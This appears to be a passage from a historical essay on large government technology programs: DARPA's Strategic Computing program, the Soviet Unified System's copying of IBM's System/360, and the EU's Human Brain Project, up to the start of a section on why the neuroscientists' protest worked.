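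Ronald Ohlander, who managed AI research in Kahn's office, had worried about this from the start. He wanted a second vehicle that researchers would control, partly to see "what a university could do with a lot less money". In 1985 Carnegie Mellon University offered to convert two Chevrolet vans for less than $1.2 million. Kelly objected that there was only enough money for one test vehicle, but eventually agreed. Budget cuts then reduced the order to one van, which the university called NavLab.

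NavLab, Carnegie Mellon's robot van, moved at ten centimeters per second in its first tests. That speed would have looked bad at a press demonstration, but nobody had promised Congress a faster one. The van carried its own computers and sensors, and the graduate students rode in it. Carnegie Mellon's earlier robots had mistaken tree trunks for roads, and its researchers could tolerate more errors of that kind while they tried different ways of combining cameras with a laser range finder.

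The two projects also helped each other. In 1986 Carnegie Mellon gave Martin a route planner, an obstacle detector and the beginnings of a large library of image-processing programs. The land vehicle's best results came later. In the summer of 1987 a team from Hughes, another contractor, used it for what Roland and Shiman call the first cross-country drive by an autonomous vehicle on a route it had planned itself. That November the vehicle averaged 14 kilometers an hour on the road and steered around trash cans.

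The day after that demonstration, a review panel met in Denver. Takeo Kanade, a vision researcher at Carnegie Mellon, told DARPA that the project was "too much demo-driven" and that Martin spent much of its effort looking for existing techniques. Kanade was not neutral, because his university ran the competing van, but Martin's record supports his criticism. DARPA dropped the milestones and kept the vehicle as a test bed, at $3–4 million a year. Few researchers wanted it, and DARPA canceled it in April 1988. The army had never asked for such a vehicle, and one officer complained that its size, slow speed and white color would make it an easy target.

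The land vehicle was still improving when DARPA gave up on it, so it was not a technical dead end. The failure was in Cooper's theory that applications would pull research forward. In practice, fear of a public failure kept new research off the vehicle for most of its life.

### ALVINN

NavLab became best known for ALVINN, a driving system of a kind that the 1983 plan had not foreseen. Dean Pomerleau developed it at Carnegie Mellon in the late 1980s. It was a small neural network that took in a coarse camera image and produced a steering direction, and it learned from examples of correct driving. Martin's engineers had written one program after another that tried to specify what a road looks like. ALVINN had no such specification, so when it steered badly, nobody could look up a faulty rule.

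Strategic Computing paid for NavLab and for Carnegie Mellon's research on road following, so it supported ALVINN at least indirectly. It may also have paid for work on the network itself, but that is harder to establish. Roland and Shiman write that the program "discounted" neural networks. They say a separate DARPA program for unmanned ground vehicles funded NavLab II, a later vehicle that used neural networks and reached 62 miles an hour. Whoever paid, ALVINN needed a vehicle whose operators had time to try an unplanned idea, and the operators of the official showpiece could not have spared that time.

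### Swimming and surfing

Jacob Schwartz, a New York University mathematician, took over DARPA's computing office in late 1987. He thought the agency behaved like a swimmer who picks a destination and struggles toward it whatever the current. He preferred to act like a surfer, who waits for a wave and rides it, the wave being a technical trend already under way, where a modest sum could have a large effect. An IBM official had told him that the company had to spend a billion dollars a year just to keep up with Japanese mainframes, and next to that he considered government programs "a drop in the bucket".

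Schwartz believed that machine intelligence was possible in principle, but that existing methods worked only on small problems and more money would not produce the missing ideas. He compared the effort to rowing to the moon, which extra rowers would not make possible. DARPA's computing office had budgeted $47 million for AI and robotics in 1987, and by 1989 he had cut that to less than $31 million. Funding for expert systems fell from $5.2 million in 1988 to $3 million by 1990. He ended the land vehicle project and started funding neural networks and machine learning. He also gave more to speech recognition, where researchers were developing standard tests of progress, and to NavLab, partly because of Kanade's reputation.

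The record on expert systems mostly supports him. DARPA had paid companies to write expert-system software that any application could adopt, but none of it reached the applications in usable form. Systems built for one job did better. One that tracked the readiness of the Pacific Fleet's ships cut a 15-hour staff task to 90 minutes. The pilot's associate, which combined five expert systems, fell in between. According to the Good Science Project, Lockheed's version could diagnose a stuck fuel valve and replan a mission in a March 1988 simulation, but it needed 180 minutes to work through 30 minutes of flight. The armed forces had not put a pilot's associate into service by the end of the 1990s. Expert systems were useful for narrow military tasks, but they gave little sign of leading to the broad machine intelligence at the top of the pyramid.

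Schwartz's method of funding ideas only after they gain momentum also has a weakness. If every funder waited, a technology that starts slowly, such as Arthur's design B, would never be developed. Schwartz did not follow his own rule strictly, since neural networks were still a gamble when he began to support them.

Schwartz's judgments were also personal and quick. When researchers at Carnegie Mellon showed him measurements of three years' progress in speech, driving and language, he replied that he saw no new ideas. One of them concluded that they would have received an "F" whatever they did. But Edward Feigenbaum of Stanford, a leading figure in expert systems, thought Schwartz treated him fairly. Barry Boehm, who succeeded Schwartz in November 1989, restored the AI funding after leaders of the field persuaded him that it could hardly survive without DARPA. Within about three years, Schwartz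 had reversed the program's direction and Boehm had partly restored it. Japan's ministry, meanwhile, was still completing the machine it had planned.

### Squires's funding rule

Stephen Squires, who managed the parallel computers, found a more systematic way to change course. In 1983 it was clear that many processors working together could in principle outrun one fast processor, but not how to connect them. Squires sorted projects into four stages of maturity and raised the funding at each:

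1. Researchers work out a new concept on paper.
2. They test the basic idea with a simulation or a small prototype.
3. They build a full working prototype, to find out whether the machine is useful and whether anyone could manufacture it. Universities usually needed an industrial partner by this point.
4. The machine is ready for commercial production, and DARPA may buy some for its researchers.

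Projects lost their funding if they had not made significant progress in a reasonable time, usually two years. Contractors had to let others use what they developed, so even a failed project could produce something useful. Squires also preferred to change one component at a time. The first machines had to use ordinary chips and simple designs, so that if one performed badly, the cause was likely to be its architecture rather than an exotic part.

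Squires's rule made routine the shutdowns that Scherer's cheap plan for the fighter depended on, and it did so while several designs ran in parallel. Three of them show how different they were:

- The Butterfly, from the company Bolt, Beranek & Newman, joined up to 128 commercial microprocessors to a shared memory. Each processor was powerful enough to run a whole program alone.
- Carnegie Mellon's Warp passed data along a row of processors, each of which did one operation, like workers on an assembly line.
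- The Connection Machine, from a start-up called Thinking Machines, used tens of thousands of very simple processors, each with its own small memory. Danny Hillis had designed it for AI.

These were real alternatives, since one could succeed even if the others failed. The Connection Machine did best. Squires insisted on extra links between distant processors so that it could be used for more than Hillis's AI problems. The second version, released in 1987, could sustain 2 to 10 billion calculations per second. Many of its users were scientists with large numerical problems rather than AI researchers.

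Few people knew how to program any of these designs. When Congress cut DARPA's budget in 1986, Squires cut funding for the prototypes by less than 4 percent and for the rest of his program, including general software and programming tools, by 86 percent. A working prototype was easier to defend than a half-finished tool, but the decision left users with fast machines that were hard to use.

Speed had been a means, but it gradually became the goal, as Roland and Shiman describe. Squires aimed for a computer that could perform a trillion operations per second. By 1990 he was running the work on chips, parallel machines and networks as a separate effort called High Performance Computing, which aimed at problems such as weather prediction and drug design. He no longer sought machine intelligence, which the Fifth Generation's planners had expected faster computers to bring.

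### What the freedom cost

A dozen vision contractors using different computers, languages and conventions produced parts that did not fit together. Ohlander proposed that in each field one contractor should set standards and assemble the others' work into a complete system. He retired from DARPA in 1985, before the agency formally adopted the plan. Carnegie Mellon, which had that job for vision, found that programs designed in other laboratories worked poorly outdoors and decided to write its own. Very little of the research reached the applications. The more varied a sponsor's projects are, the harder it is to combine their results, so a sponsor that needs a single finished system will always be tempted to standardize early.

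Staff turnover made this worse. Kahn, Cooper, Conway and Ohlander had all left by the end of 1985. DARPA had seven directors during the program, including one acting director, and Roland and Shiman identify at least eight attempts to impose a management scheme. Turnover did make it easier to change course. Schwartz could cancel the land vehicle without embarrassment because he had never promised it to anyone. But new managers dropped sound work as readily as unsound work. Lockheed's pilot's associate impressed the air force in 1988, and DARPA then ordered a switch from experiments to a product that could go into an existing aircraft. Carl Lizza, an air force scientist on the project, considered the result a failure, although it was officially an "unqualified success".

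Competitors also accused DARPA of favoritism. By 1993 two companies it had supported, Thinking Machines and Intel, held about two-thirds of the commercial market for massively parallel computers. That May the General Accounting Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported that DARPA had put too much emphasis on hardware while software was still "too primitive" to make the machines useful. It also found that DARPA had made no major purchases of new machines from the two companies' rivals. DARPA removed Squires in August, and a year later Thinking Machines filed for bankruptcy.

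Squires's rule may have contributed to this. If a funder gives the most money to whatever has progressed furthest, early support produces progress, which brings more support. These are the increasing returns Arthur described, and they could arise even though the program was designed to avoid an early choice. The two-year limit protected DARPA from failing projects, but no similar rule kept it from funding successful ones indefinitely.

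The program ended without any public accounting. DARPA stopped publishing annual reports on it after 1988. Squires drafted a plan for a second phase in 1989, but the agency never released it. The director did not mention Strategic Computing by name at the 1990 budget hearings, and the program formally closed on June 30, 1993. Nobody explained to Congress what had become of the work on intelligent machines. Officials may find it easier to stop a program when they do not have to admit that it failed, but the quiet ending also left the next program's sponsors with no official account of which methods had failed and why.

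### Objections and inspection

The best technical objection came early and had little effect. In 1984, the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reviewed the program's military uses. Two panel members dissented. Frederick Brooks, who had led a major software project at IBM, and Robert Everett, who had worked on the first national air defense computers, doubted that AI was as ready as DARPA believed. Brooks instead recommended powerful microcomputers, which the market was already improving. He was largely right about where computing was going, but the dissent was deep inside a report that appeared in December, after DARPA had signed its first contracts.

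Computer Professionals for Social Responsibility, a group formed in the early 1980s over the danger of nuclear war, objected to the program on safety grounds. Its members asked who would write the rules of engagement for an armed successor to the land vehicle, and whether anyone could trust software to decide when to launch weapons. They had reason to ask, since DARPA had written in its plan that in defense against nuclear missiles "almost complete reliance will have to be placed on automated systems". The group's opposition raised the program's standing in the Pentagon. DARPA soon handed its missile defense work to another office. The vehicles never became capable enough to be dangerous, so the safety objection lapsed without anyone having answered it.

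Secrecy sometimes kept developers from seeing how their systems worked in use. Carnegie Mellon built an expert system for the aircraft carrier *Carl Vinson*, but much of the navy's information was classified and the researchers had no security clearance, so they developed the program with made-up data. Whenever the navy sent a version back for improvement, it first removed the real data, and the researchers could not check what data the system had used.

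DARPA commissioned Roland and Shiman's book while the program was still running, and the agency's contracting agents spent months trying to get the right to approve the manuscript. A later office director decided that a favorable history would look like a whitewash and a critical one would help the agency's enemies, and the funding stopped. Roland and Shiman did not suspect a cover-up, but they never got full access to the records, and they found better documents in the garages, attics and basements of former employees than in DARPA's own files.

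### Many contractors, one funder

By late 1987 Strategic Computing had 153 projects at 91 institutions, compared with Japan's single institute. At its best, this gave DARPA the parallel paths that Nelson recommended. But contractors could choose their methods only as long as DARPA approved, so the program was not truly pluralistic. When Schwartz decided that AI lacked momentum, expert-system researchers across the country faced cuts at once, however good their projects were. The field's leaders went to Boehm for help because they had no other funder as large as DARPA.

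Several lines of work that DARPA neglected or cut survived because other federal agencies could fund them. The Pentagon's missile defense office put $15.2 million into Squires's program in 1987, after the budget cuts. The army helped fund the next generation of unmanned vehicles. DARPA's managers had kept computer networking out of Strategic Computing to avoid publicity, and by the time they brought it in, the National Science Foundation had taken the lead. Pluralism therefore does not necessarily require private money, but it does require a second funder that can support work the first has turned down.

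Much of the variety inside DARPA came from disagreement between officials. Kelly and Ohlander worked in different offices with different budgets, and they wanted different things from a vehicle. If they had agreed, DARPA could still have had dozens of vision contractors, but NavLab would probably not have existed.

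## The Soviet decision to copy the IBM System/360

In the mid-1960s the Soviet Union already had the kind of variety that DARPA later paid for, and its planners considered it a problem. In *Historic Review on the ES Computers Family*, Victor Przhijalkovskiy, who later ran the program that replaced this variety, counts 26 institutes and design bureaus developing computers or their parts, and more than 30 plants building them. They had no common standards, and programs for one model generally would not run on another. Between 1967 and 1969 the government decided to build one family of computers that could run programs written for the System/360, IBM's leading product. The family was officially named the Unified System (ES EVM in Russian), and Western analysts often called it Ryad ("series").

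The BESM-6, from Sergei Lebedev's institute in Moscow, was the most powerful of the domestic designs. Goodman (1979), in *Soviet Computing and Technology Transfer*, rated its processor at least ten times as powerful as that of any other Soviet computer in series production before 1973, but well below that of the American CDC 6600 of 1964. The BESM-6 was meant for scientific work, and it had too little memory and unreliable tape drives and printers.

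In Penza, Bashir Rameev had designed the Ural family, three computers of different sizes that shared much of their design. Malinovsky writes in *Pioneers of Soviet Computing* (2010) that Rameev outlined the family a year and a half before IBM published a similar idea. But the Urals were only partly compatible with one another, and Goodman describes them as difficult to program.

Software was in worse shape than hardware. Users had to write most of their own programs and repair their own machines. They often modified the machines, so even two owners of the same model could not always exchange programs. In September 1969 Anatoly Dorodnitsyn, who chaired the government's expert commission on computing, reported that the country's stock of software was about equal to America's in 1960.

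### What a shared instruction set offers

A processor can perform a limited number of basic operations, such as adding two numbers or storing a result. Each operation has a numeric code, and the full list of operations and codes is the machine's instruction set. A program is a string of these codes. If the code 90 means "add" on one machine and "store" on another, a program written for the first will produce nonsense on the second, and somebody has to rewrite it. Two machines with the same instruction set can run the same program, even if one has slow, cheap circuits and the other has fast ones.

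Machines also have to store data in the same way. IBM used eight binary digits for each character. The BESM-6 used six, and the Minsk-32, a common Soviet data-processing machine, used seven.

IBM had introduced the System/360 in 1964 as a family of small and large computers that all used the same instruction set. Goodman gives the example of a railroad yard that tracks its rolling stock on a small computer. A larger yard can run the same program on a larger model, and a yard that outgrows its computer can move to a larger one without rewriting the program.

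Anyone who built a machine with IBM's instruction set could use IBM's software, into which the company and its customers had put several billion dollars and tens of thousands of person-years. The American company RCA had already tried this. Copying the instruction set did not require copying the circuits, and the Soviet designers believed patents did not cover the instruction set.

### From plan to decree

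In 1966, Lebedev's institute received the first assignment to design a compatible family of computers. V. K. Levin, who took over the preliminary design in 1967, recalls in *An Essay on forming the Unified System of Electronic Computers* that the institute doubted the whole idea of compatibility. Lebedev told him that year that large and small machines would solve different kinds of problems, so nobody would need to move programs between them. The railroad yard example shows why he was wrong about this, though he was right about much else, including the value of connecting users to large machines through networks. Most of the other leading designers were busy with their own machines.

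In January 1967 Dorodnitsyn's commission recommended IBM's design. Malinovsky writes that only Viktor Glushkov, who directed the Institute of Cybernetics in Kiev, opposed it. That October Glushkov and Rameev sent a written objection to the Ministry of the Radio Industry, which was responsible for the project. They argued that copying the System/360, which was already several years old, would mean building the computers of the 1970s to the standards of the early 1960s and would waste what Soviet designers had learned. They wanted a new Soviet family of computers that borrowed foreign ideas selectively.

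A government decree of December 30, 1967 launched the program without adopting their proposal. *How IBM Won* (Bodrova and Kalinov, 2025) finds from declassified archives that the leadership had accepted in 1967 that its earlier efforts had failed and that the gap with the West was still growing. A design that already worked elsewhere must have looked like the safe choice.

In 1968 the Soviet Union brought its allies into the program through Comecon, the economic organization of the Soviet bloc. According to the CIA's *Soviet RYAD Computer Program* (1973), they agreed reluctantly, because they were already developing their own computers and several held licenses for incompatible Western designs. East Germany, which was already copying the System/360, insisted that the others do the same. To keep Hungary and Czechoslovakia in the program, the partners accepted a model from each that was largely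 incompatible with the rest.

### The British offer

As an alternative, the British company ICL, which hoped to compete with IBM, offered to supply full documentation for its System 4 computers, train Soviet programmers and help develop the next generation of machines. An American embargo prevented IBM from making a similar offer, so Soviet engineers had to buy System/360 machines through intermediaries and work from incomplete documents, some of them from spies.

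System 4, whose design ICL had licensed from RCA, was closely related to the System/360, so Levin thinks historians have overstated the importance of the choice between them. He is right that both options were forms of imitation and that Glushkov and Rameev's 1967 proposal was the real alternative. But working with ICL would have differed from copying IBM, because a partner can explain its design decisions, and ICL was also offering a share in designing System 4's successor.

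The radio minister, Valery Kalmykov, held a meeting in December 1969 to settle the question. Malinovsky reproduces Rameev's notes from it. M. K. Sulim, a deputy minister, said it would take 2,200 person-years to master IBM's operating system, the software that manages a computer's resources. Dorodnitsyn, whose commission had recommended IBM's design, now preferred ICL, as did Lebedev. Mstislav Keldysh, president of the Academy of Sciences, warned that unless the country designed its own machines it would "simply repeat what others have already done".

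Supporters of copying IBM argued mainly that switching to ICL would take too long. Przhijalkovskiy said it would waste design documents for 7,000 units and delay the program by a year to a year and a half. Sergei Krutovskikh, the chief designer, said the East Germans had gone too far to start again. A state planning official expected political trouble with East Germany but still favored ICL. Kalmykov acknowledged that ICL offered direct contact and a promising future partnership, but decided against it. Sulim and Rameev left the program.

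Rameev's notes may favor his own side because he had lost the argument, but Przhijalkovskiy's history also gives the work already done as a reason for staying with IBM. ICL might have been unaffordable too, since Levin writes that the government did not provide the foreign currency for a license in time. Still, no Unified System computer existed in December 1969, so two years of paperwork, an ally's investment and a delivery schedule had been enough to make the choice hard to reverse.

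### Production and the lag behind IBM

The first model, the small ES-1020, passed its tests in 1971. The Minsk plant made a small batch and within two months was redesigning it. Two larger Soviet models followed in 1972 and 1973. The CIA judged in August 1973 that the program was at least three years behind schedule. The agency thought the Soviets had counted on making 3,000 to 5,000 machines a year by 1975 but would probably make only a few hundred. The ES-1030 cost about $1.24 million at the official exchange rate, five times as much as a comparable IBM machine.

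Production eventually reached a large scale. By 1979 the Unified System accounted for about 72 percent of Soviet computers, according to Przhijalkovskiy, and in the 1980s the plants delivered 800 to 1,200 machines a year. He counts only 325 computers in the Ural family. But IBM had built more than 35,000 System/360s by 1970.

Rameev later matched each Soviet model with an IBM machine of similar speed. The table shows some of his results, as given by Malinovsky.

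| Soviet model | First produced | IBM counterpart | First produced | Lag, years | In Soviet use, January 1989 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ES-1022 | 1974 | 360/50 | 1965 | 9 | 3,396 |
| ES-1033 | 1975 | 370/145 | 1971 | 4 | 1,405 |
| ES-1035 | 1977 | 370/138 | 1976 | 1 | 1,872 |
| ES-1045 | 1979 | 3031 | 1978 | 1 | 1,069 |
| ES-1036 | 1983 | 370/148 | 1977 | 6 | 933 |
| ES-1066 and 1086 | 1984 | 3033 | 1980 | 4 | 43 |

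The lag averages a little over five years across all the models on his list, weighted by the number in use. It neither closes nor steadily widens. Comparing speed alone probably makes the Soviet machines look better than they were, because they broke down more often. The most common computer in the country in 1989 was the ES-1022, whose IBM counterpart was 24 years old.

### What copying brought

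Davis and Goodman (1978), in *The Soviet Bloc's Unified System of Computers*, called the family "effectively a reverse engineering" of IBM's. They considered it backward by Western and Japanese standards but very important to the Soviet bloc. A year later Goodman described it more exactly as functional duplication, meaning the machines ran IBM's software on circuits that Soviet-bloc engineers had designed.

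Ordinary users benefited greatly, and none of the scattered projects had achieved anything similar. Users could now get printers that handled the Russian alphabet, as well as disk storage, and plants in different countries made tapes and disks to common standards. Publishers printed 50,000 to 100,000 copies of books on programming the new machines, when 10,000 had recently been a large printing.

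The ready library of programs was more of a disappointment. Adapting IBM's operating systems was a considerable achievement, but by 1979 the engineers had adapted probably fewer application programs, the ones that do a customer's work, than they had planned. Many installations had too little memory to run them, too few people were trained to adapt them, and much of the American software did not suit Soviet needs.

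### Did copying cause the lag?

Malinovsky thinks the decision to copy the System/360 gave up a leading position that Soviet designers had won in the 1950s and 1960s. Kuzminskiy cites the Dutch computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra, who told a NATO conference in 1969 that the copying was a great victory for the United States.

A Polish computer, the ES-1032, provides some of the best evidence against this view. It had the same architecture as the Soviet models, but its designers used a full series of circuits from the American company Texas Instruments. Its processor, memory and data channels fit in one cabinet. The Soviet ES-1033, only slightly faster, needed three cabinets and almost twice the electrical power. The Soviet version of the circuits performed half as well, and military rules barred Soviet designers from using foreign parts that had no Soviet equivalent. An original Soviet design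 would have had to use the same circuits, so it would probably have lagged too.

Przhijalkovskiy, who gives this account, had his own program to defend, but the comparison is hard to explain away. It still does not address Malinovsky's other complaint, that the country lost the ability to decide for itself what to build next.

### Lock-in by imitation

IBM replaced the System/360 with the System/370, and the Soviet designers followed with a second series. For the same reasons, Comecon copied a machine from another American company, Digital Equipment Corporation, for its small computers. Goodman concluded in 1979 that the leadership had little choice but to wait and see what the United States had done before taking its next step.

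When the designers planned a third series at the end of the 1970s, they decided to stay compatible with IBM, whatever extra money and effort it took. They estimated that Soviet-bloc users would own $10–12 billion worth of application software for the existing machines, and that the world's stock of IBM-compatible software was worth $200 billion. This is an example of Arthur's increasing returns, because each new Soviet machine increased the benefit of staying compatible.

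The Soviet planners knew the System/360 worked, so they avoided the risk that Japan's ministry later took with logic programming. Nor was the design a dead end, since IBM's mainframes still run programs written for it. But once Soviet software, factories and training all depended on the design, IBM decided when it would change. Soviet engineers could begin copying a new version only after IBM had revealed it, so they would have been late even if they had made no mistakes. A proven foreign design is less likely to fail than an unproven domestic one, but a state can lock itself into either, and a state that copies a foreign design gives up control over how the design develops.

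Imitators can still lead in some technologies. Amdahl in the United States and Fujitsu and Hitachi in Japan also built IBM-compatible machines, and by the late 1970s Amdahl and Fujitsu were using a type of large integrated circuit that IBM's own computers did not yet have. They had a reason to build something better because they had to win customers from IBM. The Soviet electronics plants resisted making such circuits because they earned nothing from producing hundreds of types in small numbers. Przhijalkovskiy writes that these circuits had still not reached mass production by the end of the third series.

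### The lines that survived

Some original design continued after the decree. Plants kept making the BESM-6 into the 1980s, and Lebedev's institute developed the Elbrus supercomputers under his former student Vsevolod Burtsev. Elbrus was separate from the Unified System, but it too may have drawn on a foreign design. Goodman thought the first version was patterned on a computer from the American company Burroughs. The PS-2000, a parallel machine developed outside the program, was a success, while Levin admits that the Unified System's own parallel processors were not.

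The state paid for these lines as well. The Ministry of the Radio Industry, a major defense ministry, was responsible for both Lebedev's institute and the Unified System, and Elbrus's main customers were military. Known production of Unified System equipment used only a fraction of the country's computer-making capacity, and much of the rest was secret. Military customers could therefore keep a second approach going, as the army and other agencies did for work that DARPA had dropped. Civilian users had no such power, and the Penza plant, where Rameev had developed the Urals, switched to Unified System machines.

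### Who could inspect the machines

Copying made the technology easier to study, because Soviet bookshops sold translations of IBM's manuals. An engineer with no connection to the program could learn from them how the system was supposed to work, but less about why IBM had designed it that way. Goodman thought that Soviet specialists had gained little deep understanding from the technology they had acquired and were repeating mistakes that Western engineers had already made.

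Military inspectors controlled the finished machines, although the armed forces bought no more than a fifth of them. The inspectors required every model to withstand heavy shocks, which made the computers heavier and more expensive for everyone else. Some civilian users complained to newspapers about poor service, but they could not switch to another supplier. Some waited a year for a repair that would have taken hours or days in the United States.

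## Europe's Human Brain Project, 2013–2023

The Human Brain Project was a ten-year European Union program to simulate the human brain in a computer. European neuroscientists had more success in changing it than Soviet users had with the Unified System, which they could only complain about to a newspaper. In July 2014, nine months after the project started, more than 150 neuroscientists published a protest against it. Within eight months, the project's board had disbanded the committee that ran it, and by the end the project had given up the simulation it was funded to build.

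The European Commission, the EU's executive, picked the Human Brain Project from six finalists in a contest for large "flagship" programs. The other winner was a project on graphene, an extremely thin form of carbon. The Commission valued each award at €1 billion in its press release, *Graphene and Human Brain Project win largest research excellence award in history* (2013), but it planned to pay only about half. Scientists would have to raise the rest, mostly from national funding agencies.

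The contest was partly industrial policy. Stefan Theil writes in *Why the Human Brain Project Went Wrong* (Scientific American) that officials feared Europe was falling behind the United States in computing. Most of the 25 jurors were not neuroscientists, and the Commission kept their names secret even after the decision.

### Building a brain from single cells

The plan came from Henry Markram, a neuroscientist at the Swiss Federal Institute of Technology in Lausanne (EPFL). Markram (2012) described it as a bottom-up simulation, which starts with individual neurons, the brain's signaling cells. It works roughly like this:

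1. Researchers record the shape and electrical behavior of each type of neuron and write equations that reproduce them.
2. They work out rules for where each type sits and which other types it connects to.
3. A computer places virtual neurons and connects them according to the rules.
4. The researchers run the model, compare it with real brain tissue, and correct the data or the rules where the two differ.

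The rules are needed because nobody can measure all of the brain's 100 trillion connections. If experiments show that one type of cell connects to another a tenth of the time, the computer can connect thousands of simulated cells of both types at that rate, without anyone tracing the wiring of a real brain.

Markram had already modeled a column of rat cortex, a cylinder of tissue about half a millimeter across. When his team gave the model a simulated electrical pulse in 2008, activity spread and oscillated much as it does in living slices, although nobody had programmed that behavior. He planned to scale the model up as computers improved. The neuron counts below are round numbers calculated from the sizes in his roadmap.

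| Model | Date in the roadmap | Neurons |
|---|---|---|
| One column | 2008 | 10,000 |
| 100 columns | 2011 | 1 million |
| Rodent brain | 2014 | 100 million |
| Human brain | 2023 | 100 billion |

The last step would need a computer capable of a quintillion operations per second, which did not yet exist.

### Why critics thought it premature

Frégnac and Laurent (2014), in *Where is the brain in the Human Brain Project?*, argued that a large simulation makes sense only if data constrain it and it tests a precise hypothesis. Neuroscientists had no detailed map of the brain's connections and no common format for their data. Worst of all, nobody had stated a biological hypothesis for the simulation to test. Supporters pointed out that biologists had also criticized the Human Genome Project at first. Frégnac and Laurent replied that the genome project had a well-defined goal and mostly technological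 problems.

Markram answered that a simulation need not wait for the missing knowledge. He argued that it would combine what researchers already knew and show them which experiments to do next. That is a reasonable use for a model, but it depends on somebody doing the experiments.

Nobody knew how much detail to include, either. A modeler can treat a neuron as a point that adds up its inputs and sometimes fires, reproduce all its branches, or model it down to its molecules. Markram expected that even his quintillion-operation computer could not simulate a human brain at the molecular level. If the molecules matter, his 2023 model would have been incomplete, and if simple points are enough, most of its detail would have been wasted. Yves Frégnac, who took part in the first phase, wrote after the project ended that neuroscientists still had not decided whether the cells' electrical pulses alone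 are enough for a useful simulation (*Flagship Afterthoughts*, 2023).

Even an exact copy of a brain might explain little about how it works. Theil reports that critics compared this to copying a computer's hardware atom by atom, which would reveal almost nothing about its software. Frégnac cites the philosopher Leibniz, who wrote in 1714 that a visitor who could walk into a brain as into a mill would see mechanical parts but no thoughts. People could in principle read every value in a simulated brain and still not know why it behaved as it did.

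According to Frégnac, most participants doubted from the start that anyone could simulate a whole human brain in ten years. He and Laurent supported the project anyway, because they thought such an opportunity was unlikely to come again and trusted that scientists would settle the details together. A large budget can therefore make a field look more convinced of an approach than it is.

### The open letter and the mediation

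Germany's Bernstein centers and London's Gatsby unit, both strong in theoretical neuroscience, had withdrawn early, after a conflict with Markram over the plan in 2011. The larger break came in spring 2014, when Markram and the two other members of the executive committee prepared the second phase. They removed from the core program cognitive neuroscience, the study of how the brain produces abilities such as memory and perception. The 18 laboratory heads in that field, including their director, resigned. The committee also planned to reduce experimental work, which weakened Markram's argument that simulation and experiment would guide each other.

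On July 7, 2014, neuroscientists sent the Commission an *Open message to the European Commission concerning the Human Brain Project*. They called the project too narrow and badly governed, and asked for a transparent review before the Commission renewed it. If the review could not fix the problems, they wanted the money to go to grants for individual researchers. If the Commission did not meet these requests, they would refuse to apply for the "partnering projects" that were supposed to supply half the budget.

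Bio-IT World's *Human Brain Project Faces Growing Skepticism from Neuroscientists* (2014) counted 154 signatures on the first day, and the total eventually passed 800. The Commission initially defended the project's right to set its own scope, according to Science|Business' *Human Brain project retains the confidence of the EU* (2014), but agreed to examine its management. That autumn the project's board of directors started a mediation under Wolfgang Marquardt of the Jülich research center in Germany. His committee had 27 members from inside and outside the project.

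The mediation committee published its report in March 2015, and all but two members sided with the critics on almost every point. According to Theil's summary, the committee found that Markram and two colleagues controlled the board that divided the money among 112 institutions, and that some of the money went to their own projects. Markram also belonged to all the advisory boards, so he advised on his own work and reported to himself. The committee asked the project to reduce its activities and set concrete goals it could reach in the time available. It also wanted several models at different scales, the return of cognitive neuroscience, and open competitions for outside researchers.

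Some of the mediators were not neutral. Peter Dayan of University College London had signed the open letter, and Marquardt's institution later took over the scientific leadership from Lausanne. But anyone could check who sat on which board, and Grant reported in *Human Brain Project Reviewed* that a separate panel appointed by the Commission also asked for changes to how the project made decisions.

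The board voted to disband the executive committee on February 26, before the mediators had reported, according to Physics Today's *Changes on the horizon for Europe's Human Brain Project* (2015). In March the board restored cognitive neuroscience. By late 2016, representatives of the member states had the final say, a science board led the research, and a separate directorate managed it, according to *The Human Brain Project* (Amunts, Ebell and colleagues, 2016). Katrin Amunts of Jülich became scientific research director.

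### What replaced the simulation

In his roadmap, Markram had promised a complete rodent brain by 2014. In 2016, Amunts and colleagues were still planning a whole mouse brain, to be built from population models. These models describe the average activity of large groups of neurons, not individual cells. They need far less computing power, but Frégnac objects that they treat differences between cells as noise when those differences may carry information.

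The project's best-known medical work uses models of this kind. Researchers combine a patient's brain scans with equations for the activity of each region to estimate where epileptic seizures begin. A French trial with 356 patients is testing whether this helps surgeons.

The software behind it, The Virtual Brain, grew out of an idea from 2008, five years before the project started. The project's two brain-inspired computers, SpiNNaker and BrainScaleS, also came from earlier programs. According to a participant's review, *In Silico, Computer Simulations from Neurons up to the Whole Brain*, a group of European laboratories brought this second line of research into the project and kept it almost intact throughout. When the new leaders turned away from Markram's plan, they already had other methods and people who knew how to use them. Nelson saw this advantage in parallel paths, although here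 it came from merging older programs rather than from planning.

In a paper at the end of the project, its scientists wrote that a full replica of the brain was "neither achievable nor does it seem of clear practical use." They reached that view without having built Markram's simulation and seen it fail, so the project gave up its early commitment without learning whether it had been a mistake. Frégnac thinks the shift in methods had more to do with the new management than with a new understanding of the brain, and he leaves open whether detailed simulation is a dead end or only a very slow route.

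### EBRAINS and the official verdict

The Human Brain Project's final budget was €607 million, of which the EU paid €406 million, according to Scientific American's *Scientists Tried to Re-create an Entire Human Brain in a Computer*. The official evaluation, *Human Brain Project 10 Years Assessment* (Pipa, Chiappalone and colleagues, 2024), attributes the whole sum to the EU, but the project's own brochure, *Pioneering Digital Neuroscience*, says the total includes partners' contributions.

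The project's main legacy is EBRAINS, an online platform with more than 1,000 datasets, a detailed atlas of the human brain, simulation software and access to supercomputers. In March 2023 the Commission rejected a request for €38 million to keep it running. It then reopened the competition and in January 2024 launched a successor project with the same amount of funding, to run until 2026.

Pipa and colleagues judge the project a success. They praise its atlas, epilepsy models and 3,000 publications, and say the flagship format had the "agility" to change goals and leaders quickly. They concede that nobody fully understands the human brain yet. All five evaluators had taken part in earlier reviews of the project, so they were partly judging a course that reviewers like themselves had approved.

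The project exceeded nine of its 15 performance targets, especially those for the number of institutions that used EBRAINS or contributed to it. As with the Fifth Generation's target for inferences per second, these results show that the project did what it had by then set out to do, but not that this brought anyone closer to the original goal. The usage figures are also uncertain, because Pipa and colleagues could not separate one-time visitors from regular users or determine how many users came from outside the project.

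It is easy to see whether a human brain simulation due in 2023 has failed, but hard to say what result would justify closing a platform for "digital neuroscience", which can always add datasets and users. Frégnac complains that the project revised its objectives along the way and that the Commission often changed the reviewers, so nobody applied the same standard from start to finish. The Japanese ministry had also followed a clear bet with a vaguer program. In Europe the vaguer aim probably helped settle the dispute by giving critics and supporters something they could both work on. It also made people less likely to ask whether the money would do more good elsewhere, as the protesters had originally proposed.

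### Why the protest worked

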